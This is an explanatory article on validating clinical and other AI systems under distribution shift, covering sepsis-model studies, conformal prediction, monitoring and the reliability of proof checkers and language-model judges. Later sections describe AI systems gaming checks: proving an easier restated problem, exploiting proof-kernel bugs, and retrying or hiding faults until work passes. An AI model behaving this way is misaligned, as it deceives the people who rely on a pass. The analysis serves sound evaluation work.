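A review led by Adelaide University researchers, reported in the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found no clear guidelines for running these trials and huge variation in methods. In July, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) also found little evidence about how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends recording accuracy, along with missing data, delays and how often the system meets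 patients it doesn't support. The results can also inform later decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software in which the team used the silent phase to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

### Recalibrating or moving the threshold

If the scores rank local cases well but are too high or too low, recalibration can correct them. A common method turns each score $p$ into a new score $p'$ using two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which the clinic estimates from its own cases:

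$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Changing $a$ corrects for label shift, and changing $b$ works like temperature scaling. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Recalibration therefore can't improve how a system ranks local patients. If it ranks them badly, either someone finds a fault such as the wrong file format, or the maker has to retrain the model.

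A clinic that only needs a yes or no can move the threshold instead. Suppose the community screening service has used camera B on 99 people with the disease and wants to miss no more than 10% of such people. It sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of their scores. If the next person with the disease comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places relative to the other 99. Ten of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

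That 10% is an average over all the groups of 99 people the service might have examined. For the group it did examine, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%. With 999 diseased people and the threshold at the hundredth-lowest score, the range would narrow to roughly 8% to 12%. Any adjustment also fits chance features of the cases used to make it, so the service needs new cases to check the result.

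### The Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems

Thresholds can differ widely between hospitals that use the same product. Epic, an American supplier of electronic patient records, offers a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, which did poorly in several independent tests. In 2022 Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients.

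In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at four US health systems that had each tuned it. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency department visits, and 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in advance.

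| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
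| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Local tuning didn't put the scores from Michigan and Emory on a common scale. A score of 14 in Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

The different rates of sepsis don't explain the pattern either. MetroHealth's rate was less than half Michigan's, which by itself would lower the positive predictive value, but the value was higher at MetroHealth because the model gave far fewer false alarms there. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that starts before patients reach the hospital than the more complex sepsis that develops there. Emory and MetroHealth had more cases that began in the emergency department.

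The last row of the table affects how to read the 60%. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those cases count as missed, the same threshold catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital that is slow to run blood tests would get less from the model, even if the model ranks the remaining patients well.

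The second version performed better than the first at every site. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The second version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so its performance did not depend only on what doctors already suspected.

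However, staff saw the new model's alerts, so these weren't silent trials. An alert might have led a doctor to order the antibiotics and culture that the study's definition of sepsis required, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch and staff had already been getting alerts from the first version.

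### Counting patients or counting predictions

A later study shows that the result also depends on what the researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. They analysed 31,951 hospital visits in two ways, with an alert threshold of 25.

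| | Counting patients | Counting predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The researchers counted patients using one score per visit. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole visit if the patient didn't develop sepsis. They counted predictions by going through each visit hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours, and checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

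Counting patients makes the model look more accurate in two ways. It ignores false alerts that a patient set off days before developing sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, because they stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it. A doctor who receives an alert doesn't know whether sepsis is eight hours or five days away, so the second column is closer to the doctor's experience.

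Many hospitals mute further alerts for a few hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis muted later alerts that would have been correct. A mute setting therefore belongs in the silent trial, even though it isn't part of the model.

Wong and colleagues also counted predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tuning may explain why their results were better, but the two studies also used different time windows and methods of averaging. A hospital should count whatever leads to a decision. Counting patients makes sense if one high score puts a patient on a watch list for the whole stay, but the hospital needs to count alerts if each one calls a nurse to the bedside.

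### How many cases are enough

A trial with no failures can prove surprisingly little. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%, and it comes to about

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a clinic tests 300 cases and finds no failures, it has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 cases without a failure. If one of the first 300 cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

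Only people with the disease count toward an estimate of sensitivity. If the software detects 90 of 100 diseased people, its true sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%. At a prevalence of 2%, a study needs about 5,000 participants to find 100 diseased people, and about half of studies that size would find slightly fewer than 100.

Specialists would also have to examine all 5,000, because the missed patients are among those the software clears. Examining everyone the software flags but only a sample of the rest could leave its sensitivity uncertain. With the sensitivity and specificity from the screening example, the software would flag 335 people, including 90 with the disease, and clear 4,665, including ten with the disease. A random sample of 500 cleared people would contain about one of those ten. If it contained none, the number missed could still be as high as 28, and the sensitivity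 as low as 76%.

Recruiting in a referral clinic is a cheaper way to find people with the disease, because finding 100 of them would take only about 500 participants. This is a good way to test camera B itself. But patients there tend to have more advanced disease, so the software might miss more cases in the community than the test suggests.

These calculations assume that cases are independent. Errors tend to occur together in two photographs of the same eye, or in 20 taken on a morning when the lens was dirty, so the number of patients, or even of clinics and days, is often a better guide to the effective sample size than the number of images.

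### Failure rates that testing can't show

For some systems, even a failure rate of one in a million is far too high. A common target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce the time to about 340 years.

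Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which predicts future failures from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. They found that such models still need far too much testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of the software. If each version failed once in 10,000 cases, and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million. But different teams may make the same mistakes, and tests can't establish that failures are independent at such low rates. Showing directly that joint failures are that rare would take about 300 million cases without one. The same problem arises when a second AI system checks the first.

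The best-known version of this calculation for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Larger fleets would be much faster, but a company that changes the software or moves to snowier cities has to argue that the earlier miles are still evidence of the cars' safety.

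The argument applies only to very low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, holds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A retinal screening service's target of 90% sensitivity is well within the range that testing can verify, but testing can provide only part of the evidence for a target of one failure in a billion.

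### Conformal prediction

The reasoning behind the tenth-lowest score also works for systems with more than two possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose retinal software gives a probability to each of five grades of disease. The simplest method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

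1. Collect $n$ photographs with known grades that the developers didn't use for training.
2. For each one, calculate a nonconformity score, such as one minus the probability that the software gave to the right grade.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cutoff. With 99 photographs, this is the 90th-smallest.
4. For a new photograph, list every grade whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cutoff.

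If the cutoff is 0.8, the list includes every grade with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for moderate disease, 0.30 for severe and 0.15 for all other grades combined would get the answer "moderate or severe". This answer is useful because both grades might lead to the same referral.

The set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%, for any model and any population. A poor model still meets the guarantee but needs larger sets, and a set that always lists all five grades gives no information about which one is right.

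The proof requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one population meet this condition. The new case's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so with 99 old cases it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. If the new photograph comes from camera B and the software assigns lower confidence to the right grade in such images, the photograph's score will tend to rank higher, and the right grade will be missing from the set more often.

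### Conformal prediction in new conditions

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, tested this on real retinal photographs. They trained and calibrated their software on images from one Indian eye hospital and then used it on images from another Indian clinic. The software produces a set of possible grades for each image, and the target was for 90% of the sets to contain the right grade. For one model, 91% to 94% did on new images from the original hospital, depending on the conformal method, but only 66% to 77% did on images from the other clinic.

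The standard methods did worst on severe disease, where only 30% to 43% of their sets contained the right grade. Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all patients, so most of the errors can fall on one group. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of the images from the other clinic. Hasan and colleagues raised the figure for severe disease to 71% with a method that lists only neighbouring grades, such as "moderate to severe", though its sets were somewhat larger.

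Coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) also fell in other recent tests, by very different amounts. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports a drop from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from another device, against a target of 90%. The average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses, so the sets reflected some of the added uncertainty. In *The dashboard says "perfect"*, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) tested software that detects attacks on computer networks, using traffic recorded a year apart. Coverage fell to as low as 1.6%, against a target of 90%. Both the mix of traffic and the attacks themselves had changed.

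The simplest remedy is to repeat the four steps with local cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 2,000 blood cell images from an outside collection. The researchers used half of them to find a new cutoff, and the sets for the other half contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Repeating the steps makes the 90% figure accurate again but doesn't improve the classifier.

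### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

A clinic that has plenty of new photographs but doesn't know the right answers can sometimes use importance weighting instead. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each old case a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of input }x\text{ in the new conditions}}{\text{probability of input }x\text{ in the old conditions}}$$

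The cutoff is then the nonconformity score below which 90% of the total weight lies. This total includes the new case's weight. Since the right answer for that case is unknown, the method treats its score as infinitely high. With the correct weights, the 90% guarantee holds again under covariate shift.

To estimate the weights, the clinic can train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% when they changed the mix of inputs. Weighting raised coverage after the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

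The price is a smaller effective sample, which a common formula puts at

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In the plant-identification example, where five distant photographs out of 500 carried half the total weight, the formula gives an effective sample size of only about 20. For a new distant photograph, the cutoff would also have to be at least as high as the worst score among those five, so the app might give a very long list of plants.

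The aircraft data had only five input variables, and the researchers created the shift themselves. Weighting has done less well in some real cases. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods, with a coverage target of 95%, on pancreatic cancer samples from a different group of patients. None got above about 85%, with or without weights. There may also have been some concept shift, and the weights may not be accurate when each input consists of thousands of measurements.

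### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of shift. They give each old case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of cases, and $Z^i$ the same sequence with old case $i$ and the new case swapped. Then

$$\text{loss of coverage}\le\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

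Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. If swapping the new case with an old one doesn't change the distribution of the data, the distance is zero and there is no loss. For independent cases, each distance is at most $2d-d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions of one old case and the new one.

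In the screening example, if only the prevalence changes, from 20% to 2%, $d$ is 0.18. Each term is then at most 0.33, and a target of 90% guarantees only about 57% coverage. This guarantee is very cautious. With split conformal prediction and old cases that all come from one population, coverage can't fall by more than $d$, so it stays at 72% or above. If the software's confidence is higher for healthy eyes than for diseased ones, coverage may even rise.

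The formula also implies that when conditions drift slowly, giving the most weight to recent cases reduces the loss of coverage, because they resemble the new case most. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed well below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method came close to the target throughout. This weighting helps less after a sudden change of camera, because all the old photographs are equally out of date. A clinic also can't usually calculate $d$ for a new camera, so it can't use the bound to check whether its own prediction sets are good enough.

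### Adapting as outcomes arrive

Another approach is to adjust the cutoff after every mistake. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target error rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$ and update it after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The working rate falls after an error, which makes the next sets larger, and rises slightly after a success, which makes them smaller. A larger step size $\gamma$ makes the sets adjust faster but also makes their size fluctuate more.

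The long-run error rate approaches $\alpha$ however the data change, even under concept shift. After $T$ cases, the difference between the actual error rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With a 10% target and the researchers' step size of 0.005, the error rate could be as high as 28% after 1,000 cases, which is 18 percentage points above the target. After 10,000 cases, it could be at most about 12%. A clinic that screens 20 people a day would take about two years to reach 10,000 cases.

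The method also gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction does for exchangeable data. It guarantees coverage only on average over the stream of cases, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. A useless method that listed every grade for nine out of every ten patients and no grade for the tenth would also have 90% coverage. In practice, the adaptive method often works well. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices, and its coverage stayed near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

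The adaptive method can also correct limits that are too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a system that controls the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, applied limits calibrated on short conversations to long ones. The target was 90% coverage, but the fixed limits covered 98.8% of cases, so the system rejected work it could have allowed. The adaptive method brought coverage down to 90.0%.

This method suits share prices and computing costs because the right answer is soon known. In eye screening, it may take years to find out that the software missed a patient's disease, if anyone ever does. To find such errors sooner, the service would have to send some of the people the software clears to a specialist.

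### Monitoring after the launch

The same shortage of outcomes makes monitoring slow. Suppose sensitivity in the screening example fell from 90% to 70%. If specialists examined 200 randomly chosen cleared people each month, they would find about one missed patient every two or three months before the fall and slightly more than one a month after it. It could take most of a year to be sure that anything had changed.

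Signals that can be computed without known outcomes are available sooner, but some can be dangerously misleading. Ahmed and colleagues tested several on their network software. One common method estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. It predicted perfect accuracy for a model that had stopped detecting any attacks, because that model labelled everything harmless with high confidence. Agreement between models was also highest for this one.

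The only signal that worked in all 12 trials was how often the conformal method abstained from answering. The trials used a single pair of datasets, so the result may not carry over to medicine, but the rate takes almost no effort to record. A screening service could track it alongside the share of people it flags, and treat a sudden change in either as a reason to examine more of the people it clears. When the supplier announces a new version or the clinic buys another camera, the service can run a new silent trial before the change goes live, without waiting for a signal.

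## When an automated checker's verdict can be relied on

When a system's output is code, a proof or a written answer, another program can often check it at once, without the long wait for outcomes that eye screening involves. If the work passes, many organisations use it without having anyone read it. How reliable a pass is in new conditions depends mainly on how the checker reaches its verdict.

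| Checker | What a pass supports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement isn't what people meant, or the checker has a bug |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs fail, or the expected results were wrong |
| Static analyser or model checker | The program is free of the faults the tool can rule out | It has other faults, or runs differently from the tool's model of it |
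| Learned checker, such as a language-model judge | Work like this was usually right when it passed | The work, its difficulty or the checker has changed |

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The rules are the same for school arithmetic and for research, so a pass is no less reliable when the subject is new or the proof is very long. Relying on a pass therefore doesn't require first measuring the kernel's accuracy on a particular population of proofs.

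Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read all that code, which would be impossible, because Lean's kernel checks every line. The kernel was clearly better at checking steps than decades of human reading, and the work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were small, such as typing errors or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to find another route for one published argument, as described in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

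The kernel can't check whether the final statement means what mathematicians think it means. By the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. If someone defined one of the families so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept it. A mathematician therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. These are a tiny part of the code, and many experts are able and willing to read them for a theorem this famous.

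Checking that each statement matches the intended problem is harder when there are thousands of statements and few people to read them. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site has a separate category for valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes create the mismatch themselves by rewriting a question into an easier one and proving that instead.

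Besides the statement, a reader needs to check a proof's axioms, gaps and assumptions. Lean lets an author add new axioms or leave a gap with a placeholder called "sorry". Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, says that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute also mentions contradictory assumptions. If a theorem assumes that a number is both even and odd, anything follows from it. Software can list the axioms and placeholders, but contradictory assumptions are harder to detect automatically. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders.

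### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. The proof was wrong. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an unrelated bug in nanoda. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

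Six days earlier they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" affected the recommended way of checking proofs from untrusted authors, but the one Hulin found didn't, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains.

In November, after Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* described the usual safeguard. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This protects well against accidents but less well against a proof built to deceive, which can exploit a different bug in each checker, as the Collatz case shows. A proof written in good faith would very rarely trigger such bugs. People who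 receive proofs from strangers, or from an AI system rewarded for anything that passes, have more reason to worry. They should record the kernel's version and recheck old proofs after each fix, which takes little effort because the computer does the work.

### Test suites, static analysers and model checkers

Passing a test suite shows that a program handles the tested inputs correctly, but not that it will handle others. Suppose a booking program treats every fourth year as a leap year and passes tests for the years 2020 to 2030. The rule is correct for every date from 1901 to 2099, but if a museum uses the code to catalogue old letters, the program will accept 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. Before relying on the test results, the museum would have to find out which of its inputs the tests didn't cover.

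Teams also use test suites statistically, such as when they say their tests catch 80% of faults. That figure depends on the kinds of faults the programmers used to make. If an AI system now writes the code and makes different kinds of faults, the 80% may no longer hold, even though each test is as exact as before.

A static analyser examines code without running it, and a model checker works through the states a program can reach. Some of these tools can guarantee that a certain fault, such as division by zero, never happens. Others only look for common fault patterns, so a clean result from them means much less. Even a guarantee covers only the tool's model of the program. In 8-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 127 can give −128. A tool that treats the numbers as ordinary integers would get 128 and could approve a program that fails on the device. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model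 Checkers* (2026) therefore tests the checkers by comparing their results with those of Simulink, the design software whose diagrams they analyse. It also cites an analysis of ten industrial designs in which model checking, unlike testing, was exhaustive but had trouble with large designs.

Like proof checkers, these tools do not check whether a formal statement expresses what people intended. In hardware design, engineers state properties that a chip must have, and language models now help to write them. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that tests and proofs can satisfy the available checks without capturing everything the designers intended. For example, a proof that a chip answers every request within ten cycles does not show that the answers are correct.

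### What a pass from a learned checker means

Language-model judges, safety filters and programs that look for errors in another system's output have all learned their task from examples. Their verdicts are statistical, like a confidence score with a threshold, and have likewise been validated only under particular conditions. For a judge, the sheet recording these conditions should include the system whose work it graded, the type and difficulty of the tasks, the judge's version and prompt, and whether it had a reference answer.

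Task difficulty matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose a company tests a judge on an AI system's work, 90% of which is right. The judge passes 98% of the right work and 10% of the wrong work. The company then gives the system harder tasks, and only 30% of its work is right.

| Per 1,000 pieces of work | Original tasks | Harder tasks, same judge error rates | Harder tasks, judge passes 30% of wrong work |
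|---|---|---|---|
| Right, passed | 882 | 294 | 294 |
| Wrong, passed | 10 | 70 | 210 |
| Share of passes that are right | 99% | 81% | 58% |

The drop from 99% to 81% comes only from the system doing worse. The rest of the drop comes from the judge, which is also likely to do worse on harder tasks, because wrong answers there are often difficult to tell from right ones. A false-pass rate of 30% is plausible, since one of the mathematics verifiers in the first section passed 33.6% of wrong answers.

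The pass rate's fall from 89% to 50% gives some warning but understates the problem. The company could use the judge's old error rates to work backwards from the pass rate, as the screening service could from its share of flagged people. A pass rate of 50.4% would then give an estimate of 46% correct work, when only 30% is correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into its estimates and can let them differ between kinds of output. It says most existing evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb.

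A company that only wants to know whether it can act on a pass can simply have experts grade a random sample of the new work that passed. If 300 independent passes contain no mistakes, the error rate among passes is probably below 1%. This result holds only while the tasks, the system and the checker stay the same.

### Retrying until something passes

Many AI agents try again when a checker rejects their work. Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, and the checker passes 10% of wrong attempts. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

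$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

Suppose an agent always succeeds at 900 of 1,000 tasks and always fails at the other 100, and the checker passes all correct work and 10% of wrong work. With one attempt per task, about 1% of the passes are wrong. If the agent can retry until it passes, up to ten attempts, about 65 of the 965 passes are wrong, or nearly 7%. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a task the agent always fails at 10% over ten attempts, the checker could pass only about 1% of wrong work on each attempt.

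Errors are seldom fully independent across attempts. If the agent submits the same wrong answer ten times to a checker that always judges it the same way, the chance of a false pass stays at 10%. If the checker explains each rejection and the agent uses the explanation to hide the fault, the chance could be higher than the 65% expected from ten independent attempts. Each reported pass should therefore include the number of attempts that came before it, and a validation study should allow as many attempts as the agent will have in use.

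### Judges on unfamiliar and harder tasks

Recent studies agree that an automated judge's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) stress-tested judges by altering the work they graded. Reliability varied sharply between tasks and models, and results on free-text answers did not carry over to judging what agents do. Changes in formatting reduced reliability more than changes in meaning. A company could therefore make its judge less reliable by switching to a system that lays out its answers differently, even if the answers are equally good. The study's early results also suggest that some smaller open models judge as well as expensive ones, so a judge's price is weak evidence of its reliability.

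The model that graded answers to legal questions in the first section agreed with human graders on 88% of them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes practical legal writing, and a different model's grades differed substantially from the human ones. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may grade better, but there is probably a real difference between checking short answers and assessing a legal argument.

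This may be partly because judging a task often requires the same knowledge as doing it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that being weak at a task can make a model a less valid judge of it. It also notes that language models often produce coherent, plausible output when they are wrong, so a judge's written reasons are less reassuring than they seem.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that the summaries that were difficult for people to rate only partly overlapped with those that were difficult for models, after allowing for the summaries' quality and each rater's strictness. Consistency tended to be harder for the models to judge and coherence harder for the people. A person therefore can't reliably predict where an automated judge will go wrong from which cases seem easy to them.

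Software might make that prediction instead. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains models to estimate how reliably each of several automated judges will assess a text, based on the text's properties, and then picks the judges for that text. The summary study suggests sending people the cases that are easy for people but hard for an automated judge. Both methods need examples with known human grades, so they too are validated only under particular conditions.

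Changing the judge model also requires a new test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares four sizes of one model and four releases of another as judges on four datasets. Its easily copied tests include whether the verdict flips when two answers swap places and whether a judge prefers longer answers. The swap test needs no expert graders, and a judge whose verdict often flips isn't ready for use.

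### When a checker shares the system's mistakes

A false-pass rate of 10% is an average over the incorrect work in the validation study. The rate can be much higher for a particular system's mistakes, especially if the checker is prone to the same ones. If a programmer misreads "within 30 days" as "after 30 days" and writes both the code and its tests, the faulty code will pass. The same can happen when one copy of a language model grades another copy's answer.

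Using a model from another company as the checker helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem needed a formula for four dimensions, and a published paper had a similar formula for five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formula. Without internet access, those two and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. These three models come from different companies, yet a panel of them might well have approved the mistake unanimously.

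The benefit of a second checker depends on how far its errors coincide with those of the first. If each passes a share $p$ of wrong work, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that gets past both is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong work ($p$ = 10%) and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of it. A correlation of $\rho$ = 0.5 between their misses raises this to 5.5%, which removes half the benefit of adding the second checker. A company can estimate $\rho$ by running both checkers on the same wrong work. Mistakes the system really made are better for this than planted ones, which both checkers may catch easily.

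### Work selected or trained to pass

Developers often use a checker to improve work as well as to inspect it. They may generate 50 answers and keep the one the checker scores highest, or train a system by rewarding it for passing the check. This can produce much better work, but it also changes which mistakes remain.

A checker that always catches nine of ten equally common kinds of mistake and never catches the tenth would pass 10% of wrong work. If the system then revises everything until it passes, the only wrong work left will contain the tenth kind of mistake. The checker's false-pass rate on finished work will then be 100%, even though the checker hasn't changed. The work may be much better overall, but a pass no longer helps to separate right from wrong.

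Optimising an AI system against a checker causes a distribution shift, and the harder developers optimise, the further the system's work moves from the sample in the validation study. This affects exact checkers too. A rare bug in a proof checker matters more when an AI system is searching for anything the checker will accept. The remedy is to measure errors in the finished work with a check that played no part in producing it, such as hidden tests or expert grading. Hidden tests also gradually become less reliable once developers use the results to choose between versions.

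### When the checker is wrong and the work is right

Checkers also reject correct work, and these mistakes become a larger share of all rejections as the systems being checked improve. In the original tasks above, the judge rejected 108 pieces of work per 1,000, and 18 of those (about 17%) were correct. On the harder tasks with more false passes, it rejected 496, and six of those (about 1%) were correct.

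The experts who contributed the physics problems also supplied the answers. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's.

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways. The researchers could have used a language model to judge whether two versions were equivalent, but they considered that an unnecessary source of error, so they asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess. This made the comparison exact, but the verdicts still depended on the answer key being correct. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two of the problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading had to allow for more than one answer.

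An answer key with a few errors works well for grading a weak system but badly for grading a strong one. Suppose the key is wrong on four problems in 100. A system that gets 98 right, including those four, will be marked wrong on six, four of them because of errors in the key. A system that gets 50 right, including two of those four, will be marked wrong on 52, two of them because of errors in the key. Someone evaluating a very good system should therefore have an expert recheck every answer marked wrong before counting it as a failure.

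Reviewing only the failures biases the results, though, because it can raise a system's score but never lower it. A wrong answer that matches a wrong key goes unnoticed. When the answer is a number that is hard to guess, such a match would usually require the expert and the system to make the same mistake. That could happen here, because some of the experts used AI tools to solve their own problems. Checking a random sample of the passes would help find such cases.

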